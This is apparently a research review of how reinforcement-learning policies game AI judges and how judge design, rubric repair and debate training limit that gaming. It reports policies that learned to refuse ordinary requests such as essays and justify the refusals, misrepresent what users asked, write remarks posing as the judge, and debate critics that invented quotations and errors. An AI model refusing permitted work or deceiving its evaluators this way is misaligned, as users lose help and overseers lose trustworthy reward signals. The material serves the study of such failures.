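Two common safeguards failed as well. With the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, Liu and colleagues tried four KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy gamed the judge under all of them. They also had the reference judge write a rubric for each prompt, which the 14-billion-parameter judge used both in its own training and in training the policy. Its agreement with the reference judge rose slightly, but the gaming continued. Because this judge gave one overall score instead of marking each criterion separately, the result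 does not contradict the experiments at Scale AI, where a stronger judge greatly reduced unearned credit on rubrics.

### Judges that reason before scoring

When the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters supplied the training reward, the reference judge's scores rose along with it. The reference judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. By the usual test, these runs showed no gaming.

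The Llama policy trained with the smaller of these judges learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about personal habits, and to justify its refusals. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its answers and found this behaviour throughout. In their published example, the reference judge reasons about the refusal, accepts the policy's justification and awards a 9. The judges had already been instructed to rate an answer very poor if it was crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, sometimes to target this behaviour, but this did not help.

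The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that refused to write essays thus outscored Gemini 2.5 on creative writing. These scores include style control. Without it, the policy scored 85.6% and 34.4%, so the adjustment, which did not measure the policy's tricks, slightly raised its scores. The two Qwen policies did not reach this level on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference.

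They also tested judges that compare two answers, rewarding each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. After fine-tuning, a non-reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, and a reasoning judge of the same size agreed on 94.8%. The Llama policy gamed the non-reasoning judge in the familiar way. When trained with the reasoning judge, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, and more than 97% on both without style control. It did this partly by misrepresenting what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 often accepted the misrepresentation.

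Comparing every answer with every other made training take about six times as long. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a model for Indian languages, the judge compares each of 16 answers only with its two neighbours in a ring, which takes 16 comparisons instead of 120.

### What the reasoning judges had learned

Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges in different ways to find out why these judges led to higher reference scores. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 test answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

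| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as the policies gamed the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as the policies gamed the judge |
| 8B, imitating the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, imitating the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Showed the policies gaming the judge |
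| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Showed the policies gaming the judge |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies trained with the larger judge scored far worse with the reference judge. Two of the reasoning judges had almost identical agreement with the reference judge, at 85.9 and 86.0, but led to opposite results. Apart from size, the main difference between them was that only one had learned from the reference judge's reasoning.

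The amount of reasoning also mattered. A judge trained on brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, had an agreement of 79.9, and policies gamed it more severely than a judge that averaged 200 tokens. Both led to lower reference scores, on average, than the full version, which averaged 982 tokens. Reference scores eventually fell even with a fully trained reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, although they fell less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

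Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising only a judge's scores is not enough, and that supervising its reasoning can be critical. But a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also learn its mistakes. An answer that misleads one will then tend to mislead the other, and the reference score will rise whether or not the answers improve. A judge trained on scores alone makes more mistakes that the reference judge doesn't share and can therefore expose. This would explain both the results in the table and what the researchers found when they read the answers, but it remains an inference because nobody tested it by training a judge on a different model's reasoning. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, so the weakness was not limited to GPT-OSS-120B.

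### Larger judges on checkable questions

A task with known answers avoids the problem of a fallible reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge read the problem and the proposed solution without the correct answer or any reasoning of its own, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. To measure gaming, Wang tracked how many wrong answers the judge accepted:

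fooled fraction = (share accepted late in training − share accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − share accepted at the start)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the fraction is 0.5, because the policy has gained half of the credit that was still available for wrong answers. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. The second column gives the probability, measured before training, that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

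| Training judge | Correct scored above wrong | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

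Within each family of models, the policy fooled the larger judge less. But the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 across judges of nearly the same size from three families, so size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a judge is fooled. The best judge limited the damage but didn't teach the policy much. None of the twelve combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy by more than four percentage points on average. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one had no detectable gain even then, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve.

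The wrong answers the judges accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions with a slip, such as an incorrect final sum. The study covers one task, small models and two to four runs per combination. Claude Opus 5.5 did the computation and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

Larger judges also helped in a study of open-ended quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. A reference judge rated the policies in Elo points. In a fit across 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and type of judge, doubling the size of a non-reasoning judge was associated with a gain of 136 points, equivalent to winning about 69% of comparisons. Larger reasoning judges also helped, but less consistently. The best policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 1,507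 points, against 1,451 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The ratings come from each policy's best point in training, so they don't show whether the policies declined afterwards. They also depend on the reference judge, whose scores rose for the wrong reasons in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Test accuracy and results in training

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a preference model's accuracy on such a test and the quality of the policy it produces.

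An invented example shows how the gap can arise. Judge A misgrades 12% of answers at random. Judge B misgrades only 2%, but always gives full marks to one kind of bad answer that hardly ever appears in the test. Judge B therefore does much better on the test. In training, judge A's errors mostly cancel, but a policy trained with judge B may start to produce the answers it overrates, and their share can grow from almost none to nearly all. Liu and colleagues' test answers came from a pool of other models, so they probably included few or none of the kind their policies later learned to write.

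For preference models, how well benchmark scores predict results depends on how far training moves the policy. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for preference models, strongly predicted results in best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the preference model descended from the same base model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that preference models with higher accuracy on the same benchmark tended to train worse policies. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted policy quality much better.

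Still, across all twelve of Wang's combinations, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14), and the table above contains exceptions. Three judges scored between 0.83 and 0.84 on the initial test, but their fooled fractions ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that policies gamed the more accurate of two closely related judges in all three training runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three.

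### Evidence that cheap judges are good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is more optimistic. Researchers at Handshake AI and ETH Zurich tested 52 models as rubric markers, and the models' accuracy, measured against Claude Opus 4.6's marks, ranged from about 51% to 96%. They used twelve of these models as judges to train Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter policy on legal and financial questions from PRBench, which also has expert-written rubrics. Three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the policies, and the results below are averages over the three. F1 combines the share of a judge's credit that the reference judges confirm with the share of their credit that the judge also gives, and a perfect score is 1.

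| Training judge | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | — | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Qwen3 Next 80B made many more errors as a judge than GPT-OSS-20B, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored slightly higher on the harder HealthBench questions. On financial questions, policies trained with six of the eight judges scored 0.45 or 0.46, compared with 0.23 without training, although the judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%. Policies can therefore learn a good deal from rewards that are often wrong. The paper cites an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which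 random errors in up to 20% of coding test results lowered scores by only about one point, though a real judge's errors are more systematic.

The tolerance had limits. Policies of all three sizes scored lower after training with Qwen3 8B as judge than before, even though that judge's F1 matched Gemma 4 26B's. The researchers could not find the cause, and they left this judge out of their main charts but kept it in the tables. With LFM2 24B as judge, the smallest policy's answers to medical questions shrank from an average of 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Small policies also gained less on a mixture of harder and easier medical questions. Only three of the eleven judges with complete results raised the smallest policy above its untrained score of 0.29.

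A judge's accuracy only partly predicted policy scores. With Qwen3 8B excluded, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge. For the largest policy alone, with Qwen3 8B included, no single measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10%.

Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 to mark 1,000 medical tasks and Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45, mostly because of the difference in price per token. Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best training judge on average, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. The simple rule of taking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy came within about three points. The researchers did not train any policy with a reference judge, so nobody knows how much better such a policy would have been.

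### How both results can hold

The study's title is stronger than its text, which does not claim that judges are interchangeable. Liu and colleagues ask whether a policy's training reward and its reference score diverge, whereas this study compares judges with one another. If policies gamed every judge to a similar degree, cheap judges would still look as good as expensive ones in this comparison.

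The tasks also differ. A rubric for a medical or legal question lists particular facts an answer should contain, and a modest judge can often tell whether they are there. Liu and colleagues' judges gave a single score for how well an answer served almost any kind of request, which leaves more room for error. Rubrics can still be gamed, as policies at Scale AI did with a weak judge that marked answers against medical rubrics. A cheap judge can also be capable. Gemma 4 31B, at $0.77 per 1,000 tasks, agreed with the reference judges more often than several larger models did.

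The length of training probably matters too. The cheap-judge runs lasted about 100 steps on medical questions and 50 on legal and financial ones, and the researchers say their results may not extend to longer training. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reference score did not start to fall until about step 240, and Liu and colleagues' reasoning-judge runs began to behave differently only after step 700. Step counts are not exactly comparable, because the cheap-judge study used a learning rate five times as high as Liu and colleagues did. Some developers deliberately stop early. The Indian-language model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* comes from step 20 of training against its judge, "to limit drift", even though another checkpoint scored higher with the judge.

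In the cheap-judge study, answers grew during training to about 4,900 tokens with every judge, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. This was close to the limit of 5,000 tokens. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge on financial questions, the share rose from 9% to 96%. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra length was useful. Some of the differences between judges may also reflect how the limit affected each run.

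How each study checked its results may matter most. The cheap-judge study compared final scores from three reference judges that marked the same rubrics, and it had no separate test for gaming. Using judges from three different companies reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but a policy could still mislead all three, since the same policy misled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Rubric marks can also rise while answers get worse in ways the rubrics do not cover, as the Scale AI experiments found. The cheap-judge study's researchers stored the policies' answers, so they or others could read a sample for padding, empty claims and needless refusals without retraining.

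## Judges and critics that improve with the policy

If the judge stays the same while the policy improves, the policy has hundreds of training steps to find the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that making such a judge larger, or having it reason, may only delay or hide the gaming. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision might still work for systems that outperform people, but only if the supervisor's capability grew in proportion to that of the model it supervised and the supervisor stayed aligned with its developers' goals.

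Researchers have tried to meet this condition by having the policy judge its own answers, rewriting rubrics during training, and training the policy to criticise answers for a weaker, fixed judge. Showing that a supervisor stays aligned is harder than showing that it becomes more capable, because a judge that develops alongside the policy may develop the same blind spots.

### Training a model to judge as well as answer

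Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method trained the policy to write better answers but did little to improve its judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a meta-judge role. The same model wrote answers, scored them out of 5, and compared pairs of its own judgments to decide which was more accurate. DPO trained it on the better answers and the better judgments.

The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and ran four training iterations. In each, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. The average mark became the answer's score. To train the model's judging, they picked the answer with the most varied marks for each prompt. After the second iteration, they trained only its answering.

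The judge favoured long answers, so they also changed how they turned scores into training pairs. If the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst 3.8, the setting used in the last iteration treats answers from 4.4 to 4.8 as equally good and those from 3.8 to 4.2 as equally bad. The shortest good answer becomes the winner and the longest bad answer the loser. Length therefore decides only between answers with similar scores, and Soumik's padding experiment suggests that a preference for length does the most harm there.

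| Iteration | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval | Average length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 1,899 | 62.8% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 1,949 | 57.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 2,001 | 66.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 2,064 | 63.4% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 2,003 | 63.0% |

Answers grew only about 5% longer, far less than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. A version with the same length control but no judge training reached a win rate of 35.5%, so that training seems to have helped.

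The last column compares the model's scores with human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts. Agreement peaked after the second iteration, then fell almost to its starting level while the win rate kept rising. The paper attributes the drop to the model's answers becoming less like the human-written ones in the test. Judge training stopped after the second iteration, which may also have contributed, and with only 190 prompts some of the movement is probably chance. The paper also measured the model's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs of answers that the model had picked from seven written by the starting model. By the fourth iteration, agreement was 64.5% with judge training and 64.4% without it.

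The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. It preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first iteration and 98% in the second. Training on those choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Once most answers score close to the maximum, the judge can hardly rank them. The same model played every role, so no outside signal corrected the drift.

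### A hidden check on self-judgment

In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, a model trained on its own verdicts came to accept far more answers than were correct. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself, and DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou measured the gap with a hidden-answer audit, which compares the policy's final answers with an answer key that never enters the judge's prompt or the reward. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's pass rate ended 73.5 percentage points above the policy's accuracy, averaged over three runs.

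Zhou's explanation is that a judge who sees an answer but has no key can assess only whether the answer looks right. In most reasoning tasks, it is easier to recognise a plausible answer than to verify one. Some wrong answers therefore pass, and training makes the policy produce more of them. The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

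The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy can never exceed 1 − accuracy. If 20% of a policy's answers are right and the judge accepts all of those and 90% of the wrong ones, the gap is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. When Zhou let the policy work through the problems, accuracy was 0.836, so the gap could not exceed 0.164, and Zhou measured 0.086. The limit shows how much a policy could game the judge, not how much it will. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 0.893, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct.

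These errors differ from the surface tricks that judges often reward. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training set out their faulty arithmetic cleanly. They were also shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so a length penalty would not have caught them.

The effect also appears in other models and outside mathematics. When Zhou used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and the other two runs showed no gaming. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, without any training, picked the attempt it judged best from 16 of its own. The gap between its verdicts and hidden tests grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

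### Having the judge answer first

Zhou then tried to make the judge check answers more carefully. Telling it to recompute the solution and reject the answer when in doubt did not help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The policy's answer was visible in both cases, so Zhou concludes that it had anchored the judge, influencing what the judge took to be its own calculation.

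An independent judge settles on its own answer first and accepts only an exact match, so it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts is therefore at most its own error rate, about 7% in this experiment. A judge that accepts far more than this cannot be working independently.

Zhou also used the stricter check as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented gaming, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

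This remedy relied on a judge that was much better at the problems than the policy. The two were the same model, but the judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself, while the policy had to answer without reasoning step by step and solved about 20%. A policy at the limit of its ability would have no such judge. On the programming problems, answering first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, raising its gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. Answering first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

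The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which an essay or a piece of advice does not have. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead fix a rubric before reading the answer, but has not tested this.

### Writing rubrics around the current answers

Even a good rubric can become less useful as training goes on. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), a fixed rubric may be so strict for an untrained policy that almost every answer scores low, and so easy later that almost every answer scores high. In either case, the answers in a group get nearly the same score, so GRPO has little to learn from. The remaining differences can come from superficial shortcuts.

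*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, trains a generator model to write a new rubric for each group of answers. The generator reads the prompt and all the policy's latest answers to it, then proposes weighted yes-or-no criteria. A frozen verifier marks each answer against them. Training alternates between the generator and the policy, so the generator keeps learning from the policy's most recent answers.

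Part of the generator's reward depends on how well its criteria separate the answers:

separation reward = weighted average of [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)]

A criterion contributes the most, 0.25, when half the answers meet it, and nothing when they all do. This reward doesn't distinguish useful criteria from harmful ones, because a criterion that favours the worse half separates the answers just as well. The researchers therefore also applied each rubric to answers from the Nectar data set, which GPT-4 had ranked, and rewarded the generator when its rubric reproduced that ranking.

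The generator and policy were both copies of Qwen3-8B. The table uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge to compare the trained policy with others that learned from larger supervisors.

| Source of the reward | Size of supervisor | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | — | 38.5 | 9.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron preference model | 70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 56.2 |
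| Skywork preference model | 27B | 50.6 | 15.3 | 60.2 |
| Fixed rubrics | 235B | 58.5 | 15.7 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric | 8B | 67.1 | 21.0 | 64.3 |

Another experiment tested whether a supervisor goes out of date. After one round of training, the researchers continued training the policy with either the old generator or one updated on the policy's new answers. The updated generator improved scores on all four open-ended benchmarks, and the old one gave smaller gains. The researchers suggest that criteria fitted to the earlier policy had become too easy or had begun to produce random differences.

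None of these results measures gaming, since the researchers did not compare the training reward with a reference judge's scores during training. Tencent also deployed a model trained with the method in WeChat's search service, where it answers tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour all rose significantly, by amounts that Tencent keeps confidential. People may also spend more time with engaging but less accurate answers, so these measures are weak evidence of whether the model games its judge.

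### Repairing rubrics as the policy games them

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) designed the updates in *CARE* specifically to stop gaming. Before training, GPT-4.1 was given the rubric and wrote a reference answer to each of about 9,000 prompts. During training, a 72-billion-parameter judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. They chose the highest-scoring answer because it receives the strongest reward and is the most likely to be exploiting the rubric.

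If the judge decides that the answer met a criterion without substance, it rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. An answer that breaks a prohibition gets no reward, a rule much like the veto that Huang and colleagues used. If the judge finds no gaming, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns that into a sharper criterion.

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric checked only that the answer was a script. The policy wrote a computer program, and the judge added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast. In another, a vague criterion about supporting evidence became a requirement to name at least two studies. That change reduces the reward for empty generalities, but a policy could still meet the requirement with invented studies if the judge does not check whether they exist.

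Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps and measured how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred its answers to GPT-4.1's on 300 other prompts. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked near step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against gaming postponed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate kept rising and ended at 47%. Retraining with three different random seeds confirmed the late improvement.

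People who checked the judge's decisions about gaming agreed with 99.1% of them when the judge could see reference answers, but with only 67.1% when it could not. A policy trained without the references scored lower on two of the three sets of benchmarks than one trained on rubrics that stayed the same, so unreliable repairs to the rubrics can be worse than none.

Another weakness of rubric updates is that each is usually based on only the latest answers, so a system may reverse an earlier correction without any record of the reason for it. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *AMARIS* (2026), a language model analyses individual answers for signs of gaming and faults in the rubric, and a database stores these analyses along with every previous change. Before each update, GPT-5.1 retrieves recent summaries and relevant older ones. It can then tighten the rubric against a bad habit, raise the standard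 once the policy has mastered the current one, or leave the rubric alone. The updates run in the background, so the rubric in use may be one version out of date.

On HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.7 before training, 31.2 after training on fixed rubrics, 33.0 with the strongest rival method and 36.0 with AMARIS. Wu and colleagues evaluated each trained policy five times but did not report variation between training runs, so part of the three-point lead over the rival method could be due to chance. They report that keeping a memory reduced back-and-forth changes to the rubrics. Higher benchmark scores alone do not establish that the policy gamed the judge less.

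*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also updates policy and rubric together, and outperformed rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance by 2.0 points on average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who repaired rubrics before training in *RubricArmor*, object that all such methods respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced. Some of that behaviour will have earned a reward before the rubric changes. In CARE, a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later, so each prompt comes up only about three times in a run of 300 steps.

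These methods also only partly meet the condition on scaling supervision. CARE gets its references from GPT-4.1 and AMARIS gets its updates from GPT-5.1, both much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter policies they supervise. DynamicRubric uses a generator as small as its policy but still depends on rankings from GPT-4. A developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use.

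### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the case where the supervisor is weaker than the policy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

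In the debate, the policy plays two roles, named Alice and Bob. Alice writes a solution, then Bob reads it and writes a critique. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample its verdict eight times, and

Alice's reward = share of votes for Alice

Bob's reward = 1 − Alice's reward

If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Both roles train the same model, so the critic improves along with the policy. The judge never sees the correct answers, which the researchers use only to measure accuracy. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer.

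They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads Alice's solution alone, and with training on the correct answers.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers shows roughly how much a perfect judge could have achieved. The share of the shortfall that debate recovered is

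(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

This percentage depends on small differences between a few runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak really is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. The peak for correct answers comes from a single run.

They consider the behaviour after the peak more important. Without a critic, accuracy soon fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and the verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer. On tasks with no answer key, nobody can tell when to stop training, so a policy that stays at its peak is much more useful than one that declines after it.

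Without a critic, the policy learned to write remarks as though the judge or Bob had made them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the policy did not develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

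Slower training may explain part of the difference. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so the policy had less opportunity to game the judge in the same number of steps. But a frozen critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF in preliminary experiments, which suggests that the critic has to train alongside the policy. Two attempts to help the judge without a critic also failed. Showing it two solutions at once led to faster gaming, and requiring numbered steps eventually did too.

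### A weaker judge and a second reply

To make the judge depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Ordinary RLAIF then produced gaming sooner, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable under debate. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique compensated for much of this, bringing the policy's accuracy close to that of the policy trained by the normal judge with a single critique. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

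The debates were often poor. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed she had misread the question, and the weakened judge often accepted these claims. Alice's rebuttal used accusations and emphatic formatting, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without her rebuttal.

The researchers also instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge. Training soon made Alice ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Her peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse. The reward can thus override a harmful instruction when honesty is rewarded, but Bob's reward never depended on telling the truth.

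### Gaming by the critic

Debate can move gaming from the policy's answers to its critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, exploited the judge's preference for length, and won on almost every prompt. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed because her reward no longer depended on whether she was right.

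The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques in proportion to how far they exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, but the researchers did not test higher ones. Bob could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but accuracy held steady. A short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. However, Kenton and colleagues describe gaming by the critic as the likely default without such restrictions.

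Bob's behavior also shows that the reward matters more than the instructions. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious errors. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He behaved the same way whether he was instructed to be honest or to make the strongest case against Alice. He found real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

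Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney, who argues his side regardless of the truth. They consider his dishonesty acceptable because Alice has to write solutions that withstand the harshest attack, and only her solutions survive into the final model. The argument requires Bob's false claims to fail more often against correct solutions than his accurate claims do against wrong ones. They find the evidence on this mixed, since much of his persuasion was superficial.

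Another experiment tested whether a critic, Bob, could learn to help the judge. With access to the correct answers, Bob quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect this was because the judge's votes were too noisy or because it rarely changed its verdict.

Concurrent work by Wells, Velja and colleagues gave a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, they ran a similar debate with a Qwen3 policy on easier mathematics problems and limited the policy's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind study found that debate both improved solutions and made the judge harder to game. The DeepMind team attributes the difference to the task, which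 the Qwen policy would have largely mastered without the reasoning limit.

### Errors that judges and policies share

When the policy and judge are the same model, or have learned from similar text, the judge may miss exactly the errors the policy makes. Zhou tested this by having other models grade the wrong answers of the self-trained policy, which was based on Qwen3-4B. The last column applies the fooled fraction from Wang's experiment, which is the increase in error during training divided by the largest increase possible.

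| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.20 |

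None of the other judges was used to train the policy, but all of them accepted more of its wrong answers after training. The increase was smaller for larger Qwen models and smallest for Llama. Llama accepted only nine points more wrong answers, but it also rejected more correct ones, so its verdicts became less informative. The judges differ in size, family and strictness, so the table cannot show how much similar capability contributes to their shared errors.

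Combining judges from different families helped less than the table suggests, because the table shows the most favourable of three runs. On average over the three, the combined judges accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer more plausible makes each judge more likely to accept it. In the run shown, the three families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with 497 expected if their errors were independent. On programming problems, all three accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent errors.

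Training directly against the combined judges raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. Optimizing against several judges had taught the policy to write errors that another judge also accepted. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that preference models trained on the same data make the same systematic mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and that combining the models is not enough to correct these mistakes.

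The debate experiments point to another reason such errors spread. The gap between rewards on training problems and on unseen ones was much smaller when the judge provided the reward than when correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas each problem requires its own mathematics. A trick learned on a few prompts may therefore work on many others.

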